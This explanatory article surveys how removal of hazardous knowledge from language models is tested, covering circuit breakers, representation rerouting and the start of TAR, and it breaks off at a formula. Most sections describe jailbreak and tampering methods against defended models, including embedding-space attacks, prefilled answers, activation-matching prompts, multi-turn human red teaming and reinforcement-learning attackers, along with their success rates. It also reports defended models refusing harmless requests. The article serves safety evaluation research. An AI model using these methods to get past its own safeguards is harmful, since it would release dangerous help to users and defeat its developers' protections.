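# When tests of removal disagree: circuit breakers, representation rerouting and tamper-resistant training

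## What removal means and how it is tested

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time by estimating, from the text so far, which piece should come next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of writing. Some of that writing contains information developers don't want the model to pass on, such as how pathogens spread, how to break into a computer, or how to word a convincing fraud. Developers usually respond by training the model further on examples of refusal, but the information stays in the model, and a user who finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") can often still get it.

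Several research groups have therefore tried to remove the harmful ability altogether. Unlearning methods train a model to lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. Circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal states when it starts to produce harmful output. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards by further training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without hazardous knowledge stays safe even after a successful jailbreak, because it has no such knowledge to reveal. Removal matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's internal numbers for anyone to download and alter.

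Tests of whether these methods work often disagree. The same model can withstand thousands of hostile prompts but fail after a few steps of extra training. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what "removal" means and what each test does to the model.

### Removal and suppression

A method removes an ability or tendency when the model no longer has it, so there is nothing left to bring back. If the ability or tendency is still in the model but does not show in ordinary use, it has been suppressed. Removal and suppression can look identical to a user, who gets no useful answer in either case.

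In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction between removing the influence of training data from a model and keeping content out of its outputs. They stress that a model is not a database in which someone can find the entry for one fact and delete it. A developer can instead train a new model from scratch on data without the offending documents. Researchers commonly treat this retrained model as the "gold standard".

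A survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, turns that standard into a formula. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of the retrained model, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and let $D$ be a measure of distance between distributions. Unlearning then looks for

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*),$$

the closest distribution among those the method can reach. The formula contains two demands. The model should reveal as little as possible about the forgotten material, and it should answer everything else as before.

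Retraining a large model costs so much that testers almost never have $p^*$ to compare with. The standard also has a gap, because models generalise. As Bogen and colleagues note, a model that has never seen an in-copyright picture of Spiderman may still draw something like him. A model trained without one virology paper might similarly piece together part of its content from neighbouring papers. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", adds that lowering the probability of certain sentences is "not a deletion criterion". The model may keep a paraphrase, and even a properly retrained model may still give those sentences some probability.

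*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of removal: behavioural suppression, where only the answers change; a middle level, where the knowledge inside the model is weaker but not gone; and true forgetting, which would have to hold against an attacker with full access. Ren and colleagues conclude that no theory currently guarantees removal in a language model and no empirical method conclusively verifies it. So every removal test, meaning any procedure whose result people read as evidence of removal or suppression, is indirect.

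### Tendency and ability

A removal method may target a tendency, such as complying when someone asks for help with a crime, or an ability, meaning the knowledge or skill that the help requires. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) write in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that a model gives useful harmful information when it is both willing and capable. A model can be willing but not capable, like a small chatbot that answers a question about nerve agents with nonsense, or capable but not willing, like a model that knows the answer and declines to give it.

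Factual ability consists of specific facts that nobody can guess, so removing it could mean removing those facts. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. General knowledge rules out most other years but can't settle which of these two is right, so a model that reliably answers such questions correctly must hold the answers somewhere.

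A tendency, such as compliance with harmful requests, has no such content, so claims to have removed one are less clear than claims to have removed knowledge. A model that follows instructions at all may need only a little training to follow harmful ones. If a few training examples bring compliance back, it is therefore hard to tell whether they restored the old tendency or taught a new one.

### What a tester can get at

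Software splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its embedding. These lists, or vectors, pass through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using the model's weights. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. The model computes the intermediate results, called activations, anew for each prompt. The model's knowledge is stored in the weights, and the activations reflect the part of it that the current prompt activates.

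Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. At each step the computer compares the model's output with the desired output for a batch of examples and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Doing this to all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes an original weight matrix $W$, adds the product of two thin matrices to give $W + BA$, and trains only $B$ and $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Restoring a suppressed behaviour this way can therefore take little computing power.

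### The tests

The least demanding test changes only the prompt. A person or a second language model may reword the request, or an automatic search may append a string of odd-looking tokens. If the model then gives a harmful answer that the prompt did not contain, testers usually conclude that it already had the ability. When many prompt attacks fail, people read the result as robustness and sometimes as removal. That reading is generous, because the worst behaviour a tester finds by searching through prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. A search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since there are far more strings of twenty tokens than particles in the known universe.

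An embedding-space attack skips the text. In the version of Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, the tester keeps the weights frozen, appends some free vectors to the embedded request, and adjusts those vectors until the model begins its answer in the desired way:

$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, e_{\text{adv}}),\, y\big).$$

Here $e$ is the embedded request, $e_{\text{adv}}$ the added vectors, $\|$ joins them, $F$ is the model, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between its output and a target text $y$. The added vectors need not correspond to any words, so nobody could type them into a chat window, and the tester needs the weights to find them. Testers credit a model that withstands the attack with protection that doesn't depend only on the request's wording, and they usually count a model that fails as suppressed.

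If the target $y$ is only an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", the model has to supply the content that follows, but if $y$ is the whole answer, the optimised vectors can supply it instead. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a handful of optimised vectors can force a model to output long strings of random characters, which no model has learned. Che and colleagues guard against this problem by optimising a single attack that has to work for every question, which leaves little room to encode particular answers.

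A tester who holds the weights can also use training-free tampering, which means changing the activations during the computation, the weights, or the start of the answer without training the model. For example, the tester can cancel the activation pattern associated with refusal, delete a fraction of the weights, or write the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Such crude edits can add little information to the model, so if an ability returns, people take that as good evidence that it was there before the edit. A pass shows that these particular edits did not recover the ability.

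A capability counts as recovered only if it works again. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) makes this point for a network that detects features in its input. A recovered detector must distinguish inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not, and a larger output alone does not show that it can. For a language model, the answers must become correct as well as confident.

Another test is the fine-tuning attack, in which the tester trains the released weights further to restore the behaviour, with a budget measured in examples and training steps. If a short run brings the ability back, testers usually conclude that the earlier method had only hidden it. If recovery takes about as long as teaching a model that never had the ability, they count that as evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger argue that recovery time is hard to interpret without a reliable baseline for how many steps would indicate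 removal, and that some methods are designed to slow fine-tuning. With those methods, recovery may be slow because the model is harder to train, even though it still has the knowledge.

Fine-tuning can also simply teach the answers. Testers have ways to limit this. They can train on harmless, unrelated text, from which no model could pick up virology. Or they can follow Deeb and Roger and divide the supposedly forgotten facts into groups that give no help in guessing one another, train on some groups and examine the model on another. If accuracy rises on facts the training never mentioned, the weights must have held them. (Their formal standard for removal is zero mutual information between the final weights and the answer: had the answer been different, the weights would not be predictably different.)

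The remaining test leaves the model unchanged. The tester records the model's activations as it reads a question and trains a separate decoder, called a probe, to pick the right answer from them. Li and colleagues train a linear probe at each layer on half of their questions and score it on the other half. A probe that does well above chance shows that the information is present in the activations, even if the model answers wrongly or refuses. Deeb and Roger object to the common reading of chance performance as a sign that the information is gone. They argue that linear probes can detect information in the activations but are too weak to detect everything the weights hold.

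### How the tests relate

Some of these tests contain others. Every text prompt turns into a sequence of embeddings before the first layer processes it, so every text prompt is also a point in embedding space. The points that correspond to text are scattered through a continuous space, and an embedding-space attack may land anywhere in it. Write $S$ for the success of an attack on a given request, $V$ for the vocabulary, $E$ for the step that turns tokens into embeddings, $d$ for the length of one embedding, and $n$ for the number of positions the attacker controls. Then

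$$\max_{e \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}} S(e) \;\geq\; \max_{x \in V^n} S(E(x)).$$

The best embedding-space attack is at least as strong as the best prompt of the same length. Unrestricted tampering with the activations, including those that enter the first layer, is in turn at least as strong as the best embedding-space attack.

In practice, nobody computes these maxima. A real attack follows a gradient from some starting point until its compute budget runs out, and it may miss a solution that a person finds by writing the request in French. A model can therefore pass an embedding-space test and fail a prompt test because the embedding-space search was weak. Some defences weaken the search further by making the gradients uninformative. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs or tunes using knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) concluded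 from their work on image classifiers, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, that no single attack strategy suffices for all defences and that automation cannot replace this tuning.

Fine-tuning does not sit at the top of this ladder, although people often talk as if it did. With enough data and steps, it can teach almost anything, even to a network that starts from random weights. Every model therefore fails at an unlimited budget, and that failure doesn't show whether the capability had been removed. At a small budget, fine-tuning may not reach everything that a good prompt reaches, so a model can withstand fifty steps of it and still fail against a clever question. An attack's strength therefore doesn't determine how much its success proves. The random strings of Chen and colleagues show that the success of an embedding-space attack also proves little when the target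 gives the answer away.

Probes are less closely related to the attacks. A probe may find information that the model never uses in its answers, and it may miss information that the model could give after a little training.

If an ability is gone, an attack can't restore it without bringing in something from outside the model. A single recovery without such help therefore shows that the ability was not removed. Failed attacks can't prove removal, however many there are, because the next one might succeed.

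### Keeping score

For tendencies the standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a behaviour $y$, test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model $f$ that generates $T$ tokens:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. They fix $T$ at 512, having found that answer length on its own could change the rate by up to 30% under the older method of scoring by matching phrases.

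An ASR is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because researchers often count a request as broken if any of $K$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that at $p = 1\%$, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

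So is an ASR without its judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found 23 that gave no definition of harm. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal, others only output that could plausibly cause damage. For a method that scrambles the model's output, this choice can decide the result. A model that meets a request for bomb instructions with gibberish has not refused, so a judge that looks for refusal phrases records a successful attack. Souly and colleagues built the StrongREJECT scorer to avoid this:

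$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gibberish then scores zero, just as a refusal does. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) links this kind of structure to better agreement with human labels. A zero by itself still does not reveal whether the model was unwilling or unable, and for that one has to look at the refusal term.

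The usual test for abilities is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of Li and colleagues, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. The version in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge would help attackers. In the standard procedure, the software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most likely, without having it write an answer, so a model trained to write refusals still gets a score.

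Guessing scores 25% on average, give or take roughly 2.4 percentage points over 1,273 questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of 78% to 86% on the biology questions for four open models. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also cautions that the multiple-choice chemistry questions do not test whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation. A score far below 25% should also worry a tester, because a model needs some knowledge of the right answers to avoid them that consistently.

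General ability has to go beside all of these numbers. Overwrite a model's weights with random noise and it passes every removal test: no prompt, crude edit or short run of harmless fine-tuning gets a dangerous fact out of it, and no probe finds one. The verdict is even correct. The model is also useless. Testers therefore measure what they call utility, with benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and MT-Bench (the quality of multi-turn conversation). Che and colleagues combine the two sides in one score:

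$$\frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}.$$

$W$ is accuracy on WMDP biology, $U$ is a weighted average of utility benchmarks, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ is the treated one. The original model scores 0, and a model that guesses on WMDP but keeps the original's $U$ scores 1. Suppose the original has $W = 0.70$ and $U = 0.60$. A treated model with $W = 0.30$ and $U = 0.55$ scores 0.78, while one full of noise, with $W = 0.25$ and $U = 0.20$, scores 0.11.

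This score describes the model before anyone attacks it, so testers measure WMDP accuracy again under attack. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), for instance, records the highest accuracy across a varied set of prompt attacks.

An invented example shows how tests of the same weights can disagree about whether knowledge has been removed. A developer has tried to remove biological weapons knowledge from a model, and testers examine the model before and after. The first six rows of the table give accuracy on WMDP biology, where guessing scores 25%. The embedding-space attack uses one set of vectors for all questions, and the fine-tuning uses unrelated text.

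| Test | Before | After | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 70% | 26% | Removed |
| Best of 200 prompt attacks | 72% | 30% | Mostly removed |
| Linear probe on activations | 66% | 27% | Removed |
| Edit to activations, no training | 70% | 41% | Partly suppressed |
| Embedding-space attack | 71% | 52% | Suppressed |
| Fine-tuning, 100 steps | 69% | 63% | Suppressed |
| MMLU (general ability) | 64% | 62% | Utility kept |

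## Circuit breakers: strong against prompts, weak in embedding space

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that refusal training leaves intact the internal states that produce harmful answers, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still trigger them. They proposed training on those states directly. Their main method, representation rerouting (RR), alters a model so that when it starts to produce harmful text, its activations become unusable and it either refuses or produces nonsense.

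### How representation rerouting works

RR uses two sets of text. For the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, and they discarded any whose wording overlapped heavily with HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. The model should stay the same on the retain set, which contains ordinary instructional conversations and harmless requests that only sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused well, they added examples of refusals to the retain set so that training would not weaken those refusals.

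When a model refuses well, the harmful states that representation rerouting (RR) has to disrupt are hard to find, because a harmful request may only produce the activations that precede a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore included harmful answers in the training data without the requests that led to them, so the model had nothing to refuse.

Training uses two copies of the model. One is the frozen original. The other has LoRA adapters, the small added matrices that are the only part to change. Both copies read the same text, and the software records their activations at chosen layers. Write $h$ for the original's activation vector and $h'$ for the new model's. On text from the circuit-breaker set, the rerouting loss is

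$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h' \cdot h}{\|h'\|\,\|h\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the old state were (3, 4), a new state of (4, 3) would have a cosine of 0.96 and one of (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so training pushes the new state away from the old one only until the two are orthogonal.

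On text from the retain set, the loss is the plain distance between the two states,

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \|h - h'\|_2,$$

which grows with any change at all. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimises a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r.$$

For Llama-3, with $\alpha = 10$ and 150 steps, the two weights start near 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5. Early training therefore mostly breaks the harmful states, and later steps put increasing weight on preserving the states for ordinary text.

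Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every linear layer from 0 to 20. The run took 20 minutes on a single GPU. They also tried pushing the harmful states towards a fixed random direction, as the earlier unlearning method RMU does, but that version did not converge.

To check whether the method worked as intended, they made the Llama-3 model begin its answer with the opening of a set of drug-making instructions and compared its states with the original model's. The cosine similarity changed sharply from layer 10 onwards, before the model had generated a word of its own. It changed little at layer 5, which is below the layers they had targeted.

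The loss requires only that harmful text produce states orthogonal to the old ones at two layers, which leaves 4,095 of the space's 4,096 dimensions for the new states to occupy. It doesn't measure whether the new states still carry the same information in another form. The layers above 20 also keep their original weights, so if some input got the old states through to layer 21, those layers would turn them into the same harmful text as before.

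### The claim and the first results

Zou and colleagues made a strong claim for RR, describing it as "removing *intrinsic model hazards*—their ability to produce harmful outputs". They contrasted it with adversarial training, which fixes particular weaknesses by training a model against particular attacks. RR would count as removal if it eliminated the model's ability to produce harmful output.

They also called the method attack-agnostic. They argued that any successful attack must end with the model writing harmful text, and that the model must pass through internal states representing that text to write it. Because these states do not depend on which attack was used, they argued, breaking them should stop every attack, including those not yet invented.

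The weak point is the assumption that every attack produces the same internal states. Training breaks the states that a particular set of harmful texts produces, and an attack might reach harmful output through others. In one experiment, Zou and colleagues split the circuit-breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong in the category a model was trained on, and in other categories it depended on how similar they were to that one. Training on cybercrime, a narrow category, carried over less well than training on harmful and illegal activities in general. So although RR doesn't need examples of attacks, its training set does need to cover the relevant kinds of harm.

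The main evaluation used HarmBench requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for each model before and after RR.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B before | After RR | Mistral-7B before | After RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN (automatically evolved prompts) | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 |
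| TAP-T (prompts found on another model) | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 17.5 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG (search for a string of odd tokens) | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Translation into six languages | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 |
| Prefilled opening of the answer | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Embedding-space attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Edit to the activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
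| **Average** | **38.1** | **3.8** | **76.7** | **9.8** |

The last three attacks listed before the average require more access than a chat window provides, and they account for about two-thirds of the original Llama-3 average. Without them, RR lowers that average from 17.8% to 2.4%. The list doesn't include a fine-tuning attack, although anyone who downloads the weights could run one.

Circuit breakers hardly changed Llama-3's general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, which tests conversation quality, went from 8.05 to 8.00. Zou and colleagues also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other controls on the model's internal states. The embedding-space attack succeeded on 7.9% of requests to Cygnet, and the success rate was 0.0% for everything else in the table.

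The best evidence for the attack-agnostic claim comes from comparing RR with a third Mistral model, which Mazeika and colleagues had trained specifically to withstand GCG as part of their work on HarmBench. That model resisted GCG better than the RR model did, with an ASR of 7.8% versus 11.2%. But prefilling the start of the response broke it on 46.9% of requests, compared with 4.9% for the RR model. By the standards of 2024, RR generalized unusually well to unfamiliar attacks.

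Another experiment by Zou and colleagues suggests that we can't infer removal from such numbers, because a model with all its harmful ability intact came close to RR's scores. They trained small classifiers to monitor the activations of the ordinary refusal-trained models during an answer. If any token looked harmful, the software stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. This changes no weights and so removes nothing. Across five of the settings in the table, the better classifier lowered Llama-3's average ASR from 32.6% to 6.8%, while RR lowered it to 3.1%. For Mistral the classifier reached 14.3% and RR 11.2%, and under the embedding-space attack the classifier did slightly better than RR. Zou and colleagues point out that the attacker didn't know about the classifier, so the classifier would probably do worse against an attacker who did.

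### Re-running the embedding-space attack

Two entries in the table suggest that the embedding-space attack was weaker than it could have been. On the circuit-broken Mistral it succeeded on 15.7% of requests, while PAIR, which uses only text, succeeded on 23.3%. The best embedding-space attack should do at least as well as the best prompt of the same length. PAIR may have used longer prompts, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the embedding-space search missed stronger attacks. The attack also succeeded on only 80.4% of requests to the undefended Llama-3, even though the attack's vectors could take any values.

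Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, describe a check from image-recognition research that would have flagged the second figure. An unconstrained attack can typically get past any defence, so if one fails, the tester should suspect the evaluation before crediting the defence. They warn that the check is less reliable for language models, where even unconstrained attacks often fail without much manual work.

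They also cite two re-tests of circuit breakers from July 2024 as cases in which simple changes to an attack broke a defence that had seemed robust. Schwinn and a co-author ran the first, on the models that Zou and colleagues had published. The pair kept the original learning rate but started the search from different vectors and replaced ordinary gradient descent with signed gradient descent. In ordinary gradient descent, a small gradient means a small step. The signed version uses only the sign of each gradient component and moves every number by the same amount, so the search keeps moving where the gradient is faint. These changes required no extra computing and raised the ASR from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral.

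The pair then judged 20 generations for each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. Under this scoring, the ASR rose to 100% on both models.

That rule has a large effect on its own. Suppose each generation had an independent 20% chance of being harmful. The chance that at least one of 20 is harmful would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{20} = 1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99.$$

A model could therefore withstand four attempts in five and still have an attack success rate of about 99%. Even a 5% chance of failure per generation would give a rate of 64%. Real generations for the same request aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate how the rule works.

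The rise in ASR from 51.7% with a single generation to 100% with 20 shows that the defence did not reliably hold for any group of requests. If about half the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the score would have stayed at 51.7%.

How much an attacker gains from 20 tries depends on the request. Someone who wants a threatening letter can read all 20 and pick the best, but a novice who wants a chemical procedure may receive one correct version among 19 faulty ones and be unable to tell which it is.

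The 100% figure refutes the claim that the circuit-broken models were robust in embedding space. It is also evidence against removal, because the attack aimed only for a compliant opening and the model supplied the rest. But undefended models also reached 100%, so the test can't show how much RR weakened the harmful ability, if at all.

The single-generation figures are more informative. RR evidently made the attack harder, since the improved search succeeded on 51.7% of requests against the circuit-broken Llama-3, while even the weaker search had succeeded on 80.4% against the undefended model.

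Zou and colleagues had called the embedding-space attack "unrealistically strong", and the researchers who re-tested circuit breakers said the same of its use on closed models, whose users can send only text. The result may not be relevant to those models, but anyone who has a model's weights can run the attack.

### Attacks that stay within text

The second re-test of July 2024 avoids that objection because its attacks produce ordinary prompts, although finding those prompts requires access to the weights. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post from the research group Confirm Labs, Thompson and Sklar (2024) noted that the optimised attacks in the original evaluation all targeted the same kind of opening, such as "Sure, here are instructions". Their own attacks instead targeted the first words of the answer itself, such as "1. Choose the right airport", and they concluded that the model was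 moderately vulnerable to this change.

The evidence for this is thin because it rests on a single request, and the opening that worked was the fourth one tried. Critics objected that an attack tuned and scored on the same example shows little. The reply was that a defence that fails on the fourth try is not hard to break. Both points have some force. RR was claimed to stop unseen attacks, so one counterexample counts against that claim, but it doesn't show how much extra work RR causes an attacker.

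Thompson and Sklar's other attack did more damage. It starts with a copy of the model altered to comply with harmful requests, then searches for a prompt that makes the defended model's activations resemble the copy's. The final attack uses only that prompt, without editing the defended model or its activations. Thompson and Sklar found that this broke the model easily, even when they required the prompt to read as fluent text. The finding is consistent with the weakness in the attack-agnostic argument, because states that lead to harmful text still existed in the circuit-broken model and a prompt could reach them.

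Human attackers needed only a chat window, with no access to the weights. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers, who attack models professionally to find their faults, to converse with four defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including RR and Cygnet. Up to three red teamers worked independently on each request, each for at most 30 minutes. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then an automatic classifier confirmed it.

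The red teamers succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests, while every prompt attack in the original evaluation had scored 0%. Li and colleagues could also run six automated attacks themselves on the three defences with open weights, including RR. The human success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined automated rate, which counted a request as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded. A successful human attack on RR took 13.9 minutes on average.

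The ranking of the defences also changed. Cygnet had withstood automated attacks better than RR, but the red teamers broke it more often.

Li and colleagues caution against comparing the human and automated rates directly. The red teamers could use many turns and three settings of the model's randomness, and human attacks cost far more than automated ones. More than 91% of the successful conversations took more than one turn, while Zou and colleagues had said their work focused on single-turn conversations. Success with one of the red teamers' tactics is also weaker evidence about removal, because the attacker gives the model a harmful statement to confirm or expand on and so supplies part of the content. With other tactics, such as asking a series of questions that each look harmless, the model supplies all of it.

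By October 2025 an automated prompt attack had done better than human attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks that adapt to each one. The attack on circuit breakers used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking language model generates prompts, receives a score for how well each one worked, and updates its weights to generate better ones. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 100%, and the team checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely fooled the automatic judge.

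This result damages RR's original claim more than the embedding-space result does, since RR was supposed to withstand prompt attacks. It doesn't show how much computing power the attack needed, because Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of it and test whether a defence can be broken at all.

Their explanation of the failure is less convincing. They class circuit breakers, along with two defences that learn from examples of adversarial prompts, as training against existing attacks, and conclude that training on a fixed set of weak attacks doesn't generalise. But RR's training data consists of harmful requests and answers, with no attack prompts. An explanation closer to the method is that RR breaks the states produced by a fixed set of harmful texts, and the attacking model may have learned to write prompts that lead to harmful text through other states. This is a guess,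 because the experiment measured only the answers.

### Different tests, and weak and strong versions of one test

Some tests still find that circuit breakers stop almost all prompt attacks. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3 using Zou and colleagues' published recipe and attacked it with GCG. They used 100 prompts optimised on the defended model itself and 1,900 optimised on other models, and none worked. On a retrained Mistral, 2% of the first group and 1% of the second worked.

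Those rates and the 100% of Nasr and colleagues both come from prompt attacks on circuit-broken models, and they differ mainly in the quality of the search. Each attack gives only a lower bound on the worst that prompts can do, so the higher rate is the better estimate. The 0% remains true of GCG and is useful to someone who expects attackers to use only GCG, but it is out of date as an estimate of how the model fares against prompts in general. Likewise, 51.7% is a better estimate than 9.6% of the worst that attacks in embedding space can do, because the requests, the model and the kind of access stayed the same and only the search improved.

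The further increase from 51.7% to 100% is different, because the re-testers changed the definition of success. The 51.7% figure is the chance that a single generation is harmful, and the 100% figure is the chance that at least one of 20 is, so both can be correct.

When different tests disagree, both results can also be correct. The circuit-broken Llama-3 complied with 3.3% of requests when the attacker wrote the opening of its answer, yet people could get it to comply over the course of a conversation. This may be because its training used harmful text that starts immediately, much as a prefilled answer does, and did not cover long conversations that approach a harmful subject gradually. A stronger search for prefilled openings might raise the 3.3%, but it would not show how the model behaves in conversation.

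The distinction matters less for removal than for robustness. One harmful answer whose content came from the model shows that the ability is still there, whichever test produced it. Such answers already appeared in Zou and colleagues' own table, where the circuit-broken Mistral complied with 4.9% of harmful requests without any attack.

### Side effects, and which model was tested

A model that answers fewer requests will also give fewer harmful answers, so RR's effect on harmless requests matters when interpreting its ASR. Zou and colleagues found that RR raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Thompson and Sklar found a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

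The two results are consistent because most everyday requests come nowhere near a dangerous subject, while OR-Bench consists of requests that do. In the discussion that followed the post, a co-author reported that the RR model refused a plea for help in getting treatment for Covid "without breaking the law". The model also refused harmful requests in French and a question about putting one's boss "to sleep forever", so it wasn't merely reacting to words. RR seems to have moved the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, which may account for part of the fall in ASR.

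Wertheizer and colleagues found a further complication when they compared circuit breakers with a rival defence they were developing. The Llama-3 checkpoint that Zou and colleagues released scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, well above the undefended model's 6.44, although safety training normally lowers quality slightly. The version that Wertheizer and colleagues retrained from the recipe scored 6.24. They used a different judge from Zou and colleagues, so these scores aren't comparable with the 8.05 and 8.00 of the original evaluation.

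The public checkpoint's advantage came from an error. In 75% of its responses, it ran past the end of its answer and made up further turns of the conversation, often praising the answer. Wertheizer and colleagues traced this to a wrong setting for the token that ends a turn. The judge, itself a language model, treated the extra length as thoroughness. For one coding question, the two models wrote identical code, but the judge gave the undefended model 5 out of 10 and the circuit-broken one 9.

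The retrained Llama-3 ended its answers normally, but 77.1% of its responses to harmless OR-Bench requests were garbled, compared with 22.1% for the retrained Mistral. When asked how to write a story that might resemble a deception, a circuit-broken Mistral repeatedly produced the word "pink". The usual measures don't detect this failure, because MT-Bench has few questions near dangerous subjects and gibberish isn't counted as a refusal when it contains no refusal phrase. The retrained Llama-3's refusal rate on OR-Bench therefore fell by 48.6 percentage points, even though most of its answers became useless.

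A result for "circuit breakers" therefore depends on which copy of the model was tested. Both re-tests of July 2024 attacked the published models, whereas the near-zero GCG success rates from 2026 come from retrained ones. The retrained Llama-3 may resist GCG partly because it gives garbled replies to almost anything that resembles a harmful request, which would lower the ASR even if the harmful ability were still in the weights.

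## TAR: resistance to fine-tuning and its re-examination

The original evaluation of circuit breakers did not include fine-tuning attacks, which TAR aims to stop. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed repeatedly attacking a model during training and adjusting its weights until the attacks stop working. They assume an attacker who can change the released weights freely but has limited computing power, enough for perhaps 500 steps of fine-tuning. An attacker who could pay for much of the original training could build an unsafe model without the released one. TAR is not designed to stop prompt attacks.

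### Training against simulated attacks

TAR starts from a model that already has a safeguard, which does not need to survive tampering. To restrict knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues used a safeguard called Random Mapping, which gives each token a fixed random vector. On text from the forget set (the material the model should lose), training pushes the activations at every layer towards these vectors, while ordinary language training on a retain set preserves the model's other knowledge.

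The second phase is a nested loop. At each outer step, the software copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then measures how badly the attacked copy does on forbidden text that the attack did not use, and changes the current model so that the same attack would produce a copy that does worse. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 outer steps for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

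In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

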